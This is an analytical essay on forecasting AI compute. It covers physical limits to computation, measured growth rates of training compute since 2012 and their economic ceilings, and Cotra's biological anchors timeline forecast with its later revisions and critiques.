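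A computer at these limits could not resemble an ordinary laptop, because all its matter would have to become energy. Lloyd compares the result to a thermonuclear explosion, at a temperature of more than half a billion degrees. Correcting its errors would require 4 × 10²⁶ watts, slightly more than the Sun's output. Lloyd also calculated that a computer whose atoms stay intact, with each nucleus storing one bit, could do about 10⁴⁰ operations a second.

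Lloyd assumed that the computers of his day performed about 10¹⁰ operations a second, 40 orders of magnitude below the physical limit. He said Moore's law would close that gap in 250 years. Forty orders of magnitude are about 133 doublings, so his estimate implies a doubling time of about 1.9 years. At the two-year doubling time he gives elsewhere in the paper, closing the gap would take 266 years.

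Other writers have paired Lloyd's date with a different growth rate from his. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says Lloyd showed that an 18-month doubling cannot last past 2250, but at that rate computers would reach his limit shortly after 2200.

The limit isn't entirely settled. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* derives bounds that are a thousand times tighter than Lloyd's for a highly parallel computer and a billion times tighter for a serial one. The table starts each plain exponential at 10¹⁰ operations a second in 2000. Its last column shows when Kurzweil's formula passes each ceiling, assuming $1,000 buys a one-kilogram machine.

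| Ceiling for one kilogram | Operations per second | Doubling every 1.5 years | Every 2 years | Every 2.6 years | Kurzweil's formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bit per nucleus (Lloyd) | 10⁴⁰ | 2149 | 2199 | 2259 | 2075 |
| Serial, with gravity | 5 × 10⁴¹ | 2158 | 2211 | 2274 | 2078 |
| Parallel, with gravity | 5 × 10⁴⁷ | 2188 | 2251 | 2326 | 2086 |
| All matter converted to energy (Lloyd) | 5 × 10⁵⁰ | 2203 | 2271 | 2352 | 2090 |

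If computing grows exponentially at a constant rate, lengthening the doubling time from 1.5 to 2.6 years delays the date it reaches Lloyd's highest limit by about 150 years. Using the limit for intact atoms instead, which is more than ten orders of magnitude lower, brings the date forward by 54 to 93 years, depending on the doubling time. The growth rate therefore affects the date more than whether the computer's atoms stay intact.

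The dates from Kurzweil's formula are much earlier and closer together, because its doubling time keeps shrinking. By the late 2080s, computing power would double about every five months. If the machine weighed a tonne, the last date would be delayed only to 2094.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* judges physical limits too distant to affect forecasts of advanced AI. That is reasonable for plain exponential growth over a few decades, but the limits matter if Kurzweil's curve is extended to the end of the century. For 2100, his formula gives 2.3 × 10⁵⁸ calculations a second per $1,000, 40 million times Lloyd's highest limit for a kilogram.

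This conflict with physics depends partly on the formula's floor. With the alternative floor of 10⁻¹⁴, the curve would reach the highest limit in 2106 instead of 2090, but it would still pass the limit for intact atoms before 2100.

### All the computing the universe allows

Lloyd's limit is for one kilogram of matter, so a civilisation could compute more by building more computers. In *Universal Limits on Computation*, Krauss and Starkman (2004) looked for a limit that would hold however much matter a civilisation used.

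The argument starts from the discovery that the universe's expansion is accelerating. If it continues at a constant exponential rate, galaxies beyond a certain distance recede faster than light, and nobody here can ever reach or hear from them. This leaves a finite amount of matter to work with, even over infinite time.

Krauss and Starkman imagine a civilisation that sends out self-replicating machines at nearly the speed of light. The machines convert whatever matter they find into radiation and beam it home. Only machines that travel less than half the distance to the horizon can return anything, which limits the civilisation to an eighth of the volume within the horizon. The expansion of the universe stretches the returning radiation, so on average only an eighth of its energy arrives. The civilisation therefore collects a sixty-fourth of the energy within the horizon, or about 3.5 ×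 10⁶⁷ joules.

They then divide this by the smallest cost of processing a bit, which is again kT ln 2. Here T is the temperature of the faint radiation that the horizon itself gives off, about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin. A computer can't stay colder than its surroundings without spending energy on cooling. The division gives

1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits

as the most information that the civilisation could process in its entire future. Leaving the machines where they are and having them compute locally doesn't help, because each has only a limited time before the expansion cuts it off from home.

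Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue "for more than 600 years for any technological civilization". They don't show how they converted bits to years, but 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits is about 2³⁹⁹, and 399 doublings at 1.5 years each take 599 years. The doublings would take about 800 years at 2 years each and 1,040 at 2.6 years.

The calculation seems to start from a single bit, although computers were already processing far more than that in 2004. If one computer did 10¹⁰ operations a second in 2004, each processing one bit, and its speed doubled every 1.5 years, its running total of bits processed would reach the limit after about 510 years. If its speed doubled every 2.6 years, it would take about 880 years. Starting from all the world's computers would shorten both times further.

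It is also doubtful that the bound covers every kind of computing. The bound assumes that a computer uses kT ln 2 of energy per bit, which reversible computers avoid, so they might perform more operations than it suggests. Krauss and Starkman get the same number from the maximum entropy of the collected energy. That entropy limits how much information the machine can hold, but a reversible computer can reuse its memory.

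On the other hand, 600 years is far too long an estimate for a real civilisation. The matter in the calculation lies up to about 7 billion light years away, and in 600 years machines could travel at most 600 light years. The volume they could reach grows with the cube of time, and exponential growth in computing would eventually outpace it. That growth would therefore have to slow long before the civilisation had collected most of the energy in that matter.

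### Upper bounds and forecasts

The physical limits in these papers determine how many doublings remain but not how long each will take, so slower progress makes the final date later. Krauss and Starkman's claim that growth must end within 600 years applies only to growth that doubles every 18 months. On their reasoning, the slowdown that Koomey found would extend the possible life of an exponential trend to over 1,000 years.

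Physical limits are most useful to forecasters for ruling things out. A one-kilogram machine can't reach Kurzweil's value for 2100, and no conventional chip will run a molecule-by-molecule emulation of a brain. These conclusions hold even if the trend continues unchanged until it reaches the limit.

A physical limit provides almost no evidence that the trend will reach it. Lloyd called it "highly unlikely" that Moore's law could be extrapolated all the way to the limit. He also noted that two more decades of growth at the pace of the time would bring computers down to the scale of single atoms. Two decades later, the H100 had one transistor for every 10,000 square nanometres of silicon, a square about 200 atomic spacings wide. In the industry roadmap that Ho and colleagues cite, the spacing between transistor gates shrinks only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037.

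Clock speed also had a distant physical limit. Lloyd estimated that a bit in ordinary matter can operate at most about 10¹⁵ times a second. Intel's processors stalled at 3.8 GHz in 2004, about 18 doublings below that limit.

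## The training compute of AI models since 2012

Developers can raise training compute by spending more, so money will probably limit it long before physics does. Researchers have estimated the growth rate of training compute repeatedly since 2018. The first estimate was more than twice as high as most later ones.

### OpenAI's 2018 estimate

Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI compared 15 well-known AI systems, from the image classifier AlexNet in 2012 to the game-playing systems AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero in 2017. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) reported that the compute of the largest training runs had risen more than 300,000-fold, doubling every 3.4 months, or growing about 11.5x a year.

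Few developers stated how much compute they had used, so Amodei and Hernandez estimated it in one of two ways. If a paper described the model in enough detail, they counted the additions and multiplications needed to process one training example and multiplied by the number of examples. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, usually assuming the chips ran at a third of their peak speed. For AlexNet, both methods give about 5 × 10¹⁷ operations. Other figures involved more guesswork. For Google's translation system, they scaled up the compute of a research version by about 32, the geometric mean of 10 and 100, because the production version had used far more data.

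"AI and Compute" predicted that cost would eventually limit the trend and said that past growth couldn't show how long it would last. But new AI chips were on the way, and the hardware for the largest training runs had cost only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent a trillion dollars a year on hardware. The analysis argued that it would be "a mistake to be confident this trend won't continue in the short term".

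OpenAI's post originally gave a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to the text AI Impacts quoted. The correction to 3.4 months doubles a ten-year forecast.

### Later estimates

*Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) covers 123 notable systems going back to 1952. Training compute doubled about every 21 months until 2010, close to the pace of Moore's law, and roughly every six months after that. The paper separates a small group of unusually large models, beginning with AlphaGo in late 2015, whose compute doubled more slowly, every 9.9 months.

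Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with three times as many compute estimates. It found that training compute had grown 4.1x a year since 2010, with a 90% interval from 3.7x to 4.6x. Its more recent figures are slightly higher.

| Estimate | Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | 15 selected systems | 2012–2017 | 3.4 months | 11.5x |
| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 72 of ordinary scale | 2010–2022 | 5.7 months | 4.3x |
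| Sevilla and colleagues, 2022 | 16 of unusually large scale | 2015–2022 | 9.9 months | 2.3x |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Notable models | 2010–2024 | 5.9 months | 4.1x |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Notable models | since 2010 | 5.6 months | 4.4x |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | Frontier language models | since 2020 | 5.2 months | 5x |

Epoch AI gives the last estimate a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. The estimate covers only the largest language models, so it isn't evidence that growth among notable models as a whole has sped up.

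Epoch also checked whether growth of 4x or 5x a year would have predicted the largest models of 2023. Starting from GPT-3, growth of 4x a year gives about half of Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. For Google's Gemini Ultra, it gives 4 × 10²⁵ operations, compared with an estimate of 5 × 10²⁵. Growth of 5x a year does about as well. This is a fairly weak test, because the data behind the growth rates included GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra.

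### Why the estimate fell

OpenAI's estimate used only 15 models, but a larger sample gives nearly the same doubling time for the same years. Sevilla and colleagues found that training compute doubled every 3.7 months across 31 models from the period between AlexNet and AlphaZero. The small sample mainly made OpenAI's estimate less certain than a single figure suggested. Even with 31 models, the 95% interval runs from 2.8 to 6.2 months.

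Two extreme points had more effect. OpenAI published calculations for 11 of its 15 models, and iTnews' *AI's compute hunger outpaces Moore's law* gives OpenAI's figure for a twelfth, AlphaGo Zero, which converts to about 1.6 × 10²³ operations. A line through these 12 models has a doubling time of about 3.3 months. Leaving out AlphaGo Zero lengthens it to 3.6 months, and leaving out DQN as well lengthens it to 4.1 months. DQN, an Atari-playing system from 2013, used about a two-hundredth of AlexNet's compute. Both models steepen the line, since DQN is unusually low near the start and AlphaGo Zero is unusually high at the end. Together they raise the growth rate from about 7.5x a year to 13x.

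In later data, AlphaGo Zero came near the start of the period, so including it made growth look slower instead. Among record-setting models from 2016 to 2022, Sevilla and colleagues found a doubling time of 8.5 months with AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master, and 7.5 months without them.

The short span probably mattered most. In Sevilla and colleagues' data, compute doubled every 3.7 months through 2017 and every 4.5 months afterwards, but only every 5.7 months over the whole period. The combined trend is slower than either half because the first line ends at about 10²¹ operations and the second starts 20 times lower, at about 5 × 10¹⁹. A few very expensive projects had probably pulled up the end of the first line, and most of the models that followed were more ordinary.

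Sevilla and colleagues prefer to treat the large, expensive models as a separate trend, because companies had suddenly become willing to spend far more on them. They say they aren't confident in this distinction. They first picked out these models by eye and then chose a statistical threshold that selected them.

In the years up to 2017, researchers also made a one-time shift to training neural networks on graphics processors, which few had done before 2012. According to OpenAI, most of the results in its chart used one to eight of these chips from 2012 to 2014, and large projects used 10 to 100 in the following two years. Epoch AI suggests that researchers were catching up with hardware that already existed, and that growth slowed around 2018 when further increases required large dedicated clusters. Epoch isn't confident in this explanation, but it would explain why the fast growth ended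 while budgets were still small.

### Extending the 2018 rate to 2025

OpenAI's estimate can be tested against the largest training run with a published figure. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) cites Epoch AI's estimate that training it took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, and describes it as the largest model as of September 2025.

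AlphaGo Zero, released in October 2017, was the largest system in OpenAI's chart. Extrapolating from it at 11.5x a year gives 4 × 10³¹ operations by September 2025, which is far too high, at about 80,000 times the estimate for Grok 4.

The excessive growth rate accounts for most of this error, a factor of about 3,600. Replacing 11.5x with 4.1x lowers the forecast to 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations, which is still 22 times too high because AlphaGo Zero was so far above the trend.

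Grok 4 used about a billion times as much training compute as AlexNet, which is 30 doublings in just under 13 years, or one every 5.2 months. Extrapolating from AlexNet at today's estimated growth rate gives roughly the right compute for Grok 4 but a badly wrong figure for AlphaGo Zero.

### Ten years of growth from two years of data

Using only recent data after a trend has changed may leave the growth rate very uncertain. In 2024 Epoch AI estimated growth separately for the 27 months since Sevilla and colleagues' paper. The central estimate was 4.4x a year, close to the long-run figure, but the 90% interval ran from 1.5x to 11.8x. The table extends all three rates.

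| | Bottom of interval | Central estimate | Top of interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth per year | 1.5x | 4.4x | 11.8x |
| Doubling time | 20.5 months | 5.6 months | 3.4 months |
| Growth after 2 years | 2.3-fold | 19-fold | 139-fold |
| Growth after 10 years | 58-fold | 2.7 million-fold | 52 billion-fold |
| Time to grow 1,000-fold | 17 years | 4.7 years | 2.8 years |

The top of the interval has the same doubling time as OpenAI's 2018 estimate, and the bottom nearly matches the pace before 2010. So two years of data could not rule out a return to either the fastest measured rate or the rate of Moore's law.

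The full record since 2010 gives a much narrower range. Ten years of growth at 3.7x to 4.6x a year would multiply compute by between 480,000 and 4.2 million, so the top is only nine times the bottom. But this range assumes a constant growth rate, even though growth among the largest models slowed around 2018. The interval since 2022 depends less on that assumption, but its top is unrealistic because nobody could pay for ten years of growth at 11.8x a year.

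### More chips, longer runs and faster hardware

OpenAI's calculations for two projects show where the early growth came from. AlexNet trained on 2 chips for about 5.5 days. A 2016 Google project that searched automatically for better neural network designs used 800 chips, each 2.7 times as fast as AlexNet's, for 28 days. On a logarithmic scale, about 70% of the growth between these two projects came from using more chips, 19% from training for longer and 11% from faster chips.

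Epoch AI attributed about 40% of the growth in training compute since 2018 to the use of more chips. For the five largest models at any time, the share was 48%. Developers have also kept their chips slightly busier, but Epoch left this out of the breakdown because it had data for only 22 models.

Longer training can't continue indefinitely, because it eventually pays to wait. If a developer wants to finish a model by a certain date, a longer run has to start earlier, with worse chips and worse algorithms. Suppose that chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g. A run of length T then achieves an amount of useful training proportional to

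T × e^(−gT)

The best length for a training run is T = 1/g, where g is the combined continuous growth rate of algorithmic progress and hardware price-performance. Epoch AI estimates that algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware price-performance 1.35x, which multiply to 4.05x. This makes g the natural logarithm of 4.05, or 1.4 a year, and the best length 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch's model gives the same figure, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2 months.

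The training time of the largest language models has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. Epoch expects it to reach the limit around May 2027, with an interval from August 2025 to September 2029. If developers did nothing to compensate, growth in training compute would fall from 5x a year to about 3.6x, lowering a ten-year forecast by a factor of 29.

If budgets also stopped growing, training compute would grow only through better price-performance. At 1.35x a year, compute would double every 2.3 years and rise 20-fold in a decade, compared with nearly 10 million-fold at 5x a year.

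### The economic ceiling

Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, warned within two months of OpenAI's post that experiments growing at this rate would quickly become unaffordable. OpenAI's own figures show roughly how quickly:

1. If the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018, spending could rise 200,000-fold before one run used the world's entire yearly hardware budget of $1 trillion.
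2. Compute was growing 11.5x a year. If price-performance improved 1.35x a year, spending had to grow about 8.5x.
3. At that rate, a 200,000-fold rise takes 5.7 years and ends in early 2024.

A starting cost of $1 million would move the date to late 2024, and $9 million would move it to late 2023. Growth was so fast that this ninefold difference in starting cost would change the date by only about a year, which made the economic ceiling much easier to date than most technological limits.

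Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser made a similar argument in a 2022 report for CSET, a research centre that studies security and new technology. As Sevilla and colleagues summarise it, they extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling and concluded that cost, chip supply and engineering problems made it unsustainable. They thought a slowdown might already have begun. But Lohn and Musser also wrote that the same doubling had continued "more or less uninterrupted from AlexNet to GPT-3", which doesn't fit the estimates. GPT-3 used about 3 × 10²³ operations, 600,000 times as many as AlexNet, which works out to a doubling every 4.8 months. At 3.4 months per doubling, the largest model of May 2020 would have used over 200 times as much compute as GPT-3.

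The critics were right that the 2018 rate could not last. The spending ceiling gave the latest date by which the trend had to end, but it seems to have ended several years earlier, when companies stopped raising their budgets so fast. Sevilla and colleagues cite rough estimates of $35 million for training AlphaGo Zero in 2017, $12 million for the StarCraft-playing AlphaStar in 2019 and $4.6 million for GPT-3. These costs were tiny compared with the world's hardware budget.

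Sevilla and colleagues suggest that the chip shortage of 2020 to 2022 might have contributed to the slowdown, since graphics processors in Germany and Austria sold for up to three times their list price in 2021. But the shortage can't explain why the slowdown began around 2018. The timing fits better with their other suggestions, that training one model across thousands of chips was a hard engineering problem and that some companies may have kept their largest models secret.

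Anyone who took these warnings to mean that compute would soon stop growing would have greatly underestimated later training compute. It rose about 1,700-fold from GPT-3 to Grok 4, or roughly 4.2x a year for five years.

### Larger budgets and smaller training runs

A developer's total compute can grow while its largest training run shrinks. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that AI companies were spending much of their compute on experiments to find better training methods. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic argued that a company should get the algorithm right before paying for a very large run. Grok 4 may illustrate the risk, because it trained on more data than any earlier model but was not much better than smaller models such as GPT-5.

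The published trends largely exclude this spending on experiments. Sevilla and colleagues counted only the final training run of each model, so a company that moved compute from one giant run to thousands of small ones would appear to have reduced its compute. Training compute is therefore becoming a less reliable measure of how much hardware AI development uses.

Secrecy also makes training compute harder to estimate. Epoch AI estimates 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 but labels the figure speculative, with a plausible range from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. Random errors of this size mostly average out over many models, but errors shared across models don't. If Epoch's estimates for recent models were all too low by a factor of three, true growth since 2020 would be about 6x a year instead of 5x.

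It is unclear whether the trend has continued since Grok 4, which Epoch AI lists as the largest known training run. At 5x a year, the largest run would have reached 10²⁷ operations by the end of 2025. Companies may well have passed that level without publishing enough detail for an estimate.

### Spending in 2026

The large cloud companies were expected to make capital investments of nearly $700 billion in 2026, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Some of this pays for data centre leases and power contracts rather than chips. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year.

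AI developers can't pay for all of this growth from their own profits. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes planned projects costing tens to hundreds of billions of dollars each. It uses Anthropic's plans as a test case and concludes that raising money is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle to growth.

The obstacle may still be only a few years away. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic now spends close to $40 billion a year on compute. If that spending kept growing 4x a year, it would reach $700 billion a year by late 2028, as much as the cloud companies' entire investment in 2026.

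The supply of AI chips is growing more slowly than the largest training runs. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023. Leading developers can outpace the total for a while by using a larger share of it. If training compute kept growing 5x a year after runs stopped getting longer, the share of the supply that one run needs would double every year. Even a 5% share would reach 100% in a little over four years. Epoch AI argues that the largest developers could then grow only as fast as chip production.

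### What the trend would require in 2030

Chips also need data centres to house them. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips, and the largest sites use close to a gigawatt, according to Epoch AI. An H100 has a peak speed of about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second. Running at a third of its peak speed for 8.6 months, Colossus 2 could train a model with about 1.1 × 10²⁸ operations, 22 times as many as Grok 4. If training compute grew 5x a year from Grok 4, it would reach that level in mid-2027.

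Meta expects its Hyperion site to have the computing power of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. A training run of the same length there would use 2.8 × 10²⁸ operations, but the trend reaches that figure in January 2028, before the run would have started. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, so developers who want to stay on the trend will probably have to split training runs between sites.

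The table shows what training would require by mid-2030 if compute grew from Grok 4's level at different rates. It assumes an 8.6-month training run with chips at a third of their peak speed. It also assumes that an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023, that price-performance improves by 49% a year, and that energy efficiency doubles every 2.6 years from 2022.

| Growth per year | Operations in largest run | Equivalent number of H100s | Cost of chips | Power for chips |
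|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4x | 5 × 10²⁹ | 69 million | $130 billion | 6 gigawatts |
| 5x | 1.6 × 10³⁰ | 210 million | $390 billion | 17 gigawatts |
| 6x | 4 × 10³⁰ | 520 million | $960 billion | 43 gigawatts |
| 11.5x, OpenAI's 2018 rate | 1 × 10³² | 14 billion | $25 trillion | 1,100 gigawatts |

Cooling and other equipment would add to the cost and power. The growth rates in the first three rows all lie within Epoch's 90% interval for growth since 2020, but the highest cost in those rows is over seven times the lowest.

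Past growth in spending on individual machines supports only the lowest of these rates. At the prices assumed in the table, the chips in Colossus 2 would cost about $14 billion in 2026. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the hardware cost of leading machines grew 1.9x a year. If that continued, a leading machine would cost about $140 billion by mid-2030, roughly what 4x yearly growth in training compute requires. Growth of 5x a year would cost nearly three times as much, or require several such machines to work on one model.

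## The biological anchors forecast and its revisions

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), Ajeya Cotra forecast when transformative AI might arrive, meaning AI with an effect at least as large as that of the industrial revolution. Cotra was a researcher at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system, then used trends in hardware prices, spending and algorithms to estimate when somebody could afford it. Her median date was about 2050. In 2022 she moved it to about 2040, and a later recalculation with measured growth rates gives about 2030.

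### How much computation the training would take

Cotra first asked how much computation the training would need with 2020 methods. Nobody knew, so she used six estimates based on biology, which she called anchors.

| Anchor | What training would take |
|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain does while a person grows up |
| Short, medium and long horizon (three anchors) | Enough to train a neural network that does about as much computation per second as a brain |
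| Genome | Enough to train a network whose size matches the information in the human genome |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' brains have done over evolutionary history |

All six anchors depend on how much computation a brain does. *Biological Anchors*, a 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, gives her range as 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations a second, which includes both Moravec's estimate and Kurzweil's. The lifetime anchor is the middle of that range, 10¹⁵, multiplied by the roughly one billion seconds in the first 30 years of life, which gives 10²⁴ operations. GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 20 times as many operations to train and did not transform the economy, so this anchor, taken at face value, was too low.

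The three horizon anchors take more steps. Cotra fixed the size of the network from the brain estimate and used scaling laws, which relate a network's size to the data it needs, to work out how many examples it would have to learn from. The training compute is then

operations per second × seconds of experience per example × number of examples

The middle term, the horizon, is the amount of experience needed before feedback shows whether a change to the network helped. Predicting the next word of a text takes about a second. Learning an unfamiliar video game might take hours, and a one-hour horizon multiplies the requirement by 3,600 compared with a one-second horizon. Cotra's short-horizon anchor covered 1 to 1,000 seconds.

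She then gave each anchor a weight. According to Epoch AI, the weights added up to 90%, and the remaining 10% allowed for the possibility that every anchor was far too low. The resulting distribution was very wide. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, puts the typical requirement twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's 10²³ operations, which places the centre at about 10³⁵.

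### From a requirement to a date

The forecast turns the requirement into a date by projecting the price of computing, how much a developer will spend on a single training run, and how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement.

| Constant | Cotra's value in 2020 |
|---|---|
| Operations per dollar in 2025 | 4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Time for the price of computing to halve | 2.5 years |
| Most operations a dollar can ever buy | 10²⁴ |
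| Cost of the largest training run in 2025 | $1 billion |
| Time for that cost to double after 2025 | about 2 years |
| Most that anyone will spend on one run | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, growing 3% a year |
| Time for algorithms to halve the requirement | 2 to 3.5 years, depending on the anchor |

*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar, 2023) quotes Cotra's reasons for most of these values. Prices had fallen slowly from 2008 to 2018 but faster over the preceding decades, and she didn't want to extend the slow decade's trend over a much longer period. She called her hardware forecasts the estimates "most likely to be knowably mistaken", because she had neither read the industry's technical forecasts nor interviewed hardware experts. Her forecasts seemed solid to her only until about 2040.

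She derived the growth rate of spending from a guess that by 2040 an AI company could spend $100 billion on the computing for one run. Starting from $1 billion in 2025, spending would have to double about every two years. She based the 1% limit on the Manhattan Project, which cost about 1.7% of one year's American GDP spread over five years, and the Apollo programme, which cost about 3.6% spread over its four peak years.

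The long-run limit on hardware has only a modest effect on the forecast, because the model passes most of the anchors before reaching it. Going from 4 × 10¹⁷ to 10²⁴ operations per dollar takes 21 halvings of the price, or 53 years, so a steady trend reaches the limit in 2078.

With Cotra's preferred constants, the model gives an 8% probability that somebody could afford to train transformative AI by 2030, rising to about 46% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, according to Hadshar. Epoch AI puts the model's median at 2052. Actually building the system could take longer.

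### Moving one constant at a time

The full model has a separate growth path for each anchor. A simpler version with a single requirement of 10³⁵ operations is enough to show which constants matter. For year y, it multiplies three quantities:

1. Operations per dollar, 4 × 10¹⁷ × 2^((y − 2025)/2.5).
2. Dollars spent on the largest run, starting at $1 billion in 2025 and doubling every 2 years until they reach 1% of American GDP (about $21 trillion in 2020, growing 3% a year).
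3. The gain from better algorithms since 2020, 2^((y − 2020)/3).

By 2049, a dollar buys about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, the largest run costs about $500 billion, and algorithms are about 800 times as efficient as in 2020. The product is 1.2 × 10³⁵, just above the requirement. That date is close to the full model's median of 2052.

Cotra also capped the total gain from algorithms at one to five orders of magnitude, depending on the anchor. The table shows the results of halving and doubling each time constant, first without a cap and then with a cap of three orders of magnitude.

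| Constant changed | Date with no ceiling on algorithms | Date with a ceiling of 1,000-fold |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2049 | 2049 |
| Price of computing halves every 1.25 years | 2041 | 2041 |
| Price of computing halves every 5 years | 2057 | 2066 |
| Spending doubles every year | 2049 | 2049 |
| Spending doubles every 4 years | 2052 | 2053 |
| Algorithms halve the requirement every 1.5 years | 2041 | 2048 |
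| Algorithms halve the requirement every 6 years | 2056 | 2056 |

Faster growth in spending doesn't move the date. Spending reaches 1% of GDP in 2042 with Cotra's doubling time and in 2033 with the shorter one, and after 2042 both runs have the same budget. Changing the speed of either hardware or algorithmic progress moves the date by about eight years in either direction, unless the ceiling on algorithmic progress limits the effect. With the lower ceiling, doubling the speed of algorithmic progress brings the date forward by only a year.

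Much slower growth in spending does delay the forecast date. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 superforecasters, people with unusually good forecasting records, and some of its questions matched inputs to Cotra's model. The median superforecaster answers implied that the price of computing would halve every 4.1 years, and that the largest training run would cost $35 million in 2024, with that cost doubling every 8.4 years. When Hadshar put these answers into Cotra's spreadsheet, along with faster algorithmic progress, the model's median date moved to about 2090. Spending growth was the biggest cause of the difference. In the simplified version, the superforecasters' spending figures alone delay the date to 2061, or to 2069 with the ceiling.

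By 2023, when Hadshar wrote, Epoch AI's estimates already showed that one of those inputs, the $35 million forecast, was too low. The superforecasters also didn't accept the rest of Cotra's model. With their own inputs, it gave about a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but they put the chance at 3.75%. Their survey defined transformative AI by a year of 15% growth in world output.

### What changed in 2022

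Two years after the report, Cotra put the probability at 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of about 2040. Only one of her main reasons for the change was a correction to a constant, the number of operations a dollar could buy in 2020, which she had set nearly ten times too low. A newer chip offered 2 to 3 times as many operations per dollar, large companies paid a third to a half of the rental price she had used, and developers were keeping their chips busy about half the time instead of a third. She left the halving time at 2.5 years.

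The other reasons concerned what transformative AI requires and how progress happens:

- She lowered the bar. She had pictured a system that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, including scientific research. By 2022 she thought that automating most AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems would soon help to automate everything else.
- She gave more weight to short horizons. A system that writes code might speed up AI research without being able to learn unfamiliar skills quickly, and she had expected that ability to be the expensive part of training.
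- She expected useful AI to attract more research funding and to do some of the research itself, so that progress would be faster than a trend line suggests.
- Deep learning had kept improving with scale, and on some benchmarks it had beaten the forecasts.

In the simplified version, the tenfold correction to hardware brings the date forward by about four years. Shortening the horizon from an hour to a minute, an invented example, cuts the requirement 60-fold and brings the date forward by about seven years. Together, the two changes move the date to 2039. The hardware correction, which changes a constant, could therefore account for a fair part of the ten-year revision, although Cotra put it last in a list ordered roughly by importance.

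### Whether the brain has anything to do with it

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, rejected the method altogether. *Biological Anchors* describes his argument that evolution and human researchers design things so differently that the computation evolution used is no guide to how much researchers will need. He also expected researchers to find new methods that would change the requirement abruptly, which no steady rate of algorithmic progress could capture. People had tried biological estimates before, and according to the same post, he predicted that two years before the end of the world somebody would publish another one that put human-level AI 30 years away.

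Yudkowsky's critique, written as a dialogue, has an imagined Open Philanthropy reply that the model already includes a term for algorithmic progress, and that anyone who doubts the term can set it to an extreme value without changing the answer much. In the simplified version of the model, this is true only with a low limit on total algorithmic progress. Without that limit, the forecast date is about as sensitive to algorithmic progress as to hardware prices.

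Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy answered in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of the critique attacked assumptions the report explicitly did not make about how transformative AI would come about. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepted most of the specific weaknesses people had pointed out but argued that the method was useful for setting bounds on the date. This claim is more modest and easier to defend, but the bounds depend on the same growth constants as the median, so an error in those constants shifts both the bounds and the median.

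*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* credits both Cotra and Yudkowsky. Progress had mostly followed measurable trends, as Cotra assumed, and no new method of the kind Yudkowsky described had appeared by early 2026. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if the current methods were going to take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find better ones first, so the date should be earlier than Cotra's. According to the retrospective, he was right to expect an earlier date, though so far the reason has been faster progress with the current methods.

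### A forecast that evidence barely moves

Another objection is that the distribution is too wide. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* notes that the requirements span more than 20 orders of magnitude. Learning that one anchor is wrong changes little when the range is so wide. The 2026 retrospective argues that AI systems have already outgrown the shortest horizon anchor and that few human projects need the longest. Yet keeping only a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days gives almost the same date as the full mixture, because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out.

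That could mean the forecast is robust, or that experience can't change it much. The model gave transformative AI only an 8% chance of arriving by 2030. If it hasn't arrived by then, the new median is the old 54th percentile, probably just a few years after 2052, so a decade of observation would hardly have changed the forecast. According to the retrospective, it is hard to tell whether averaging the anchors worked as intended or was lucky.

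The model's uncertainty is also oddly placed, with a broad distribution for the requirement but single values for the growth rates. It therefore treats an annual rate projected to 2100 as known exactly. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report* mainly criticises this, and adds that prices will probably fall more slowly than Cotra assumed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made a similar point about single values and called the model overconfident, though he expected algorithms to improve faster than Cotra did. In the simplified version, giving the hardware halving time a range from 1.25 to 5 years would spread the date for one fixed requirement over at least 16 years.

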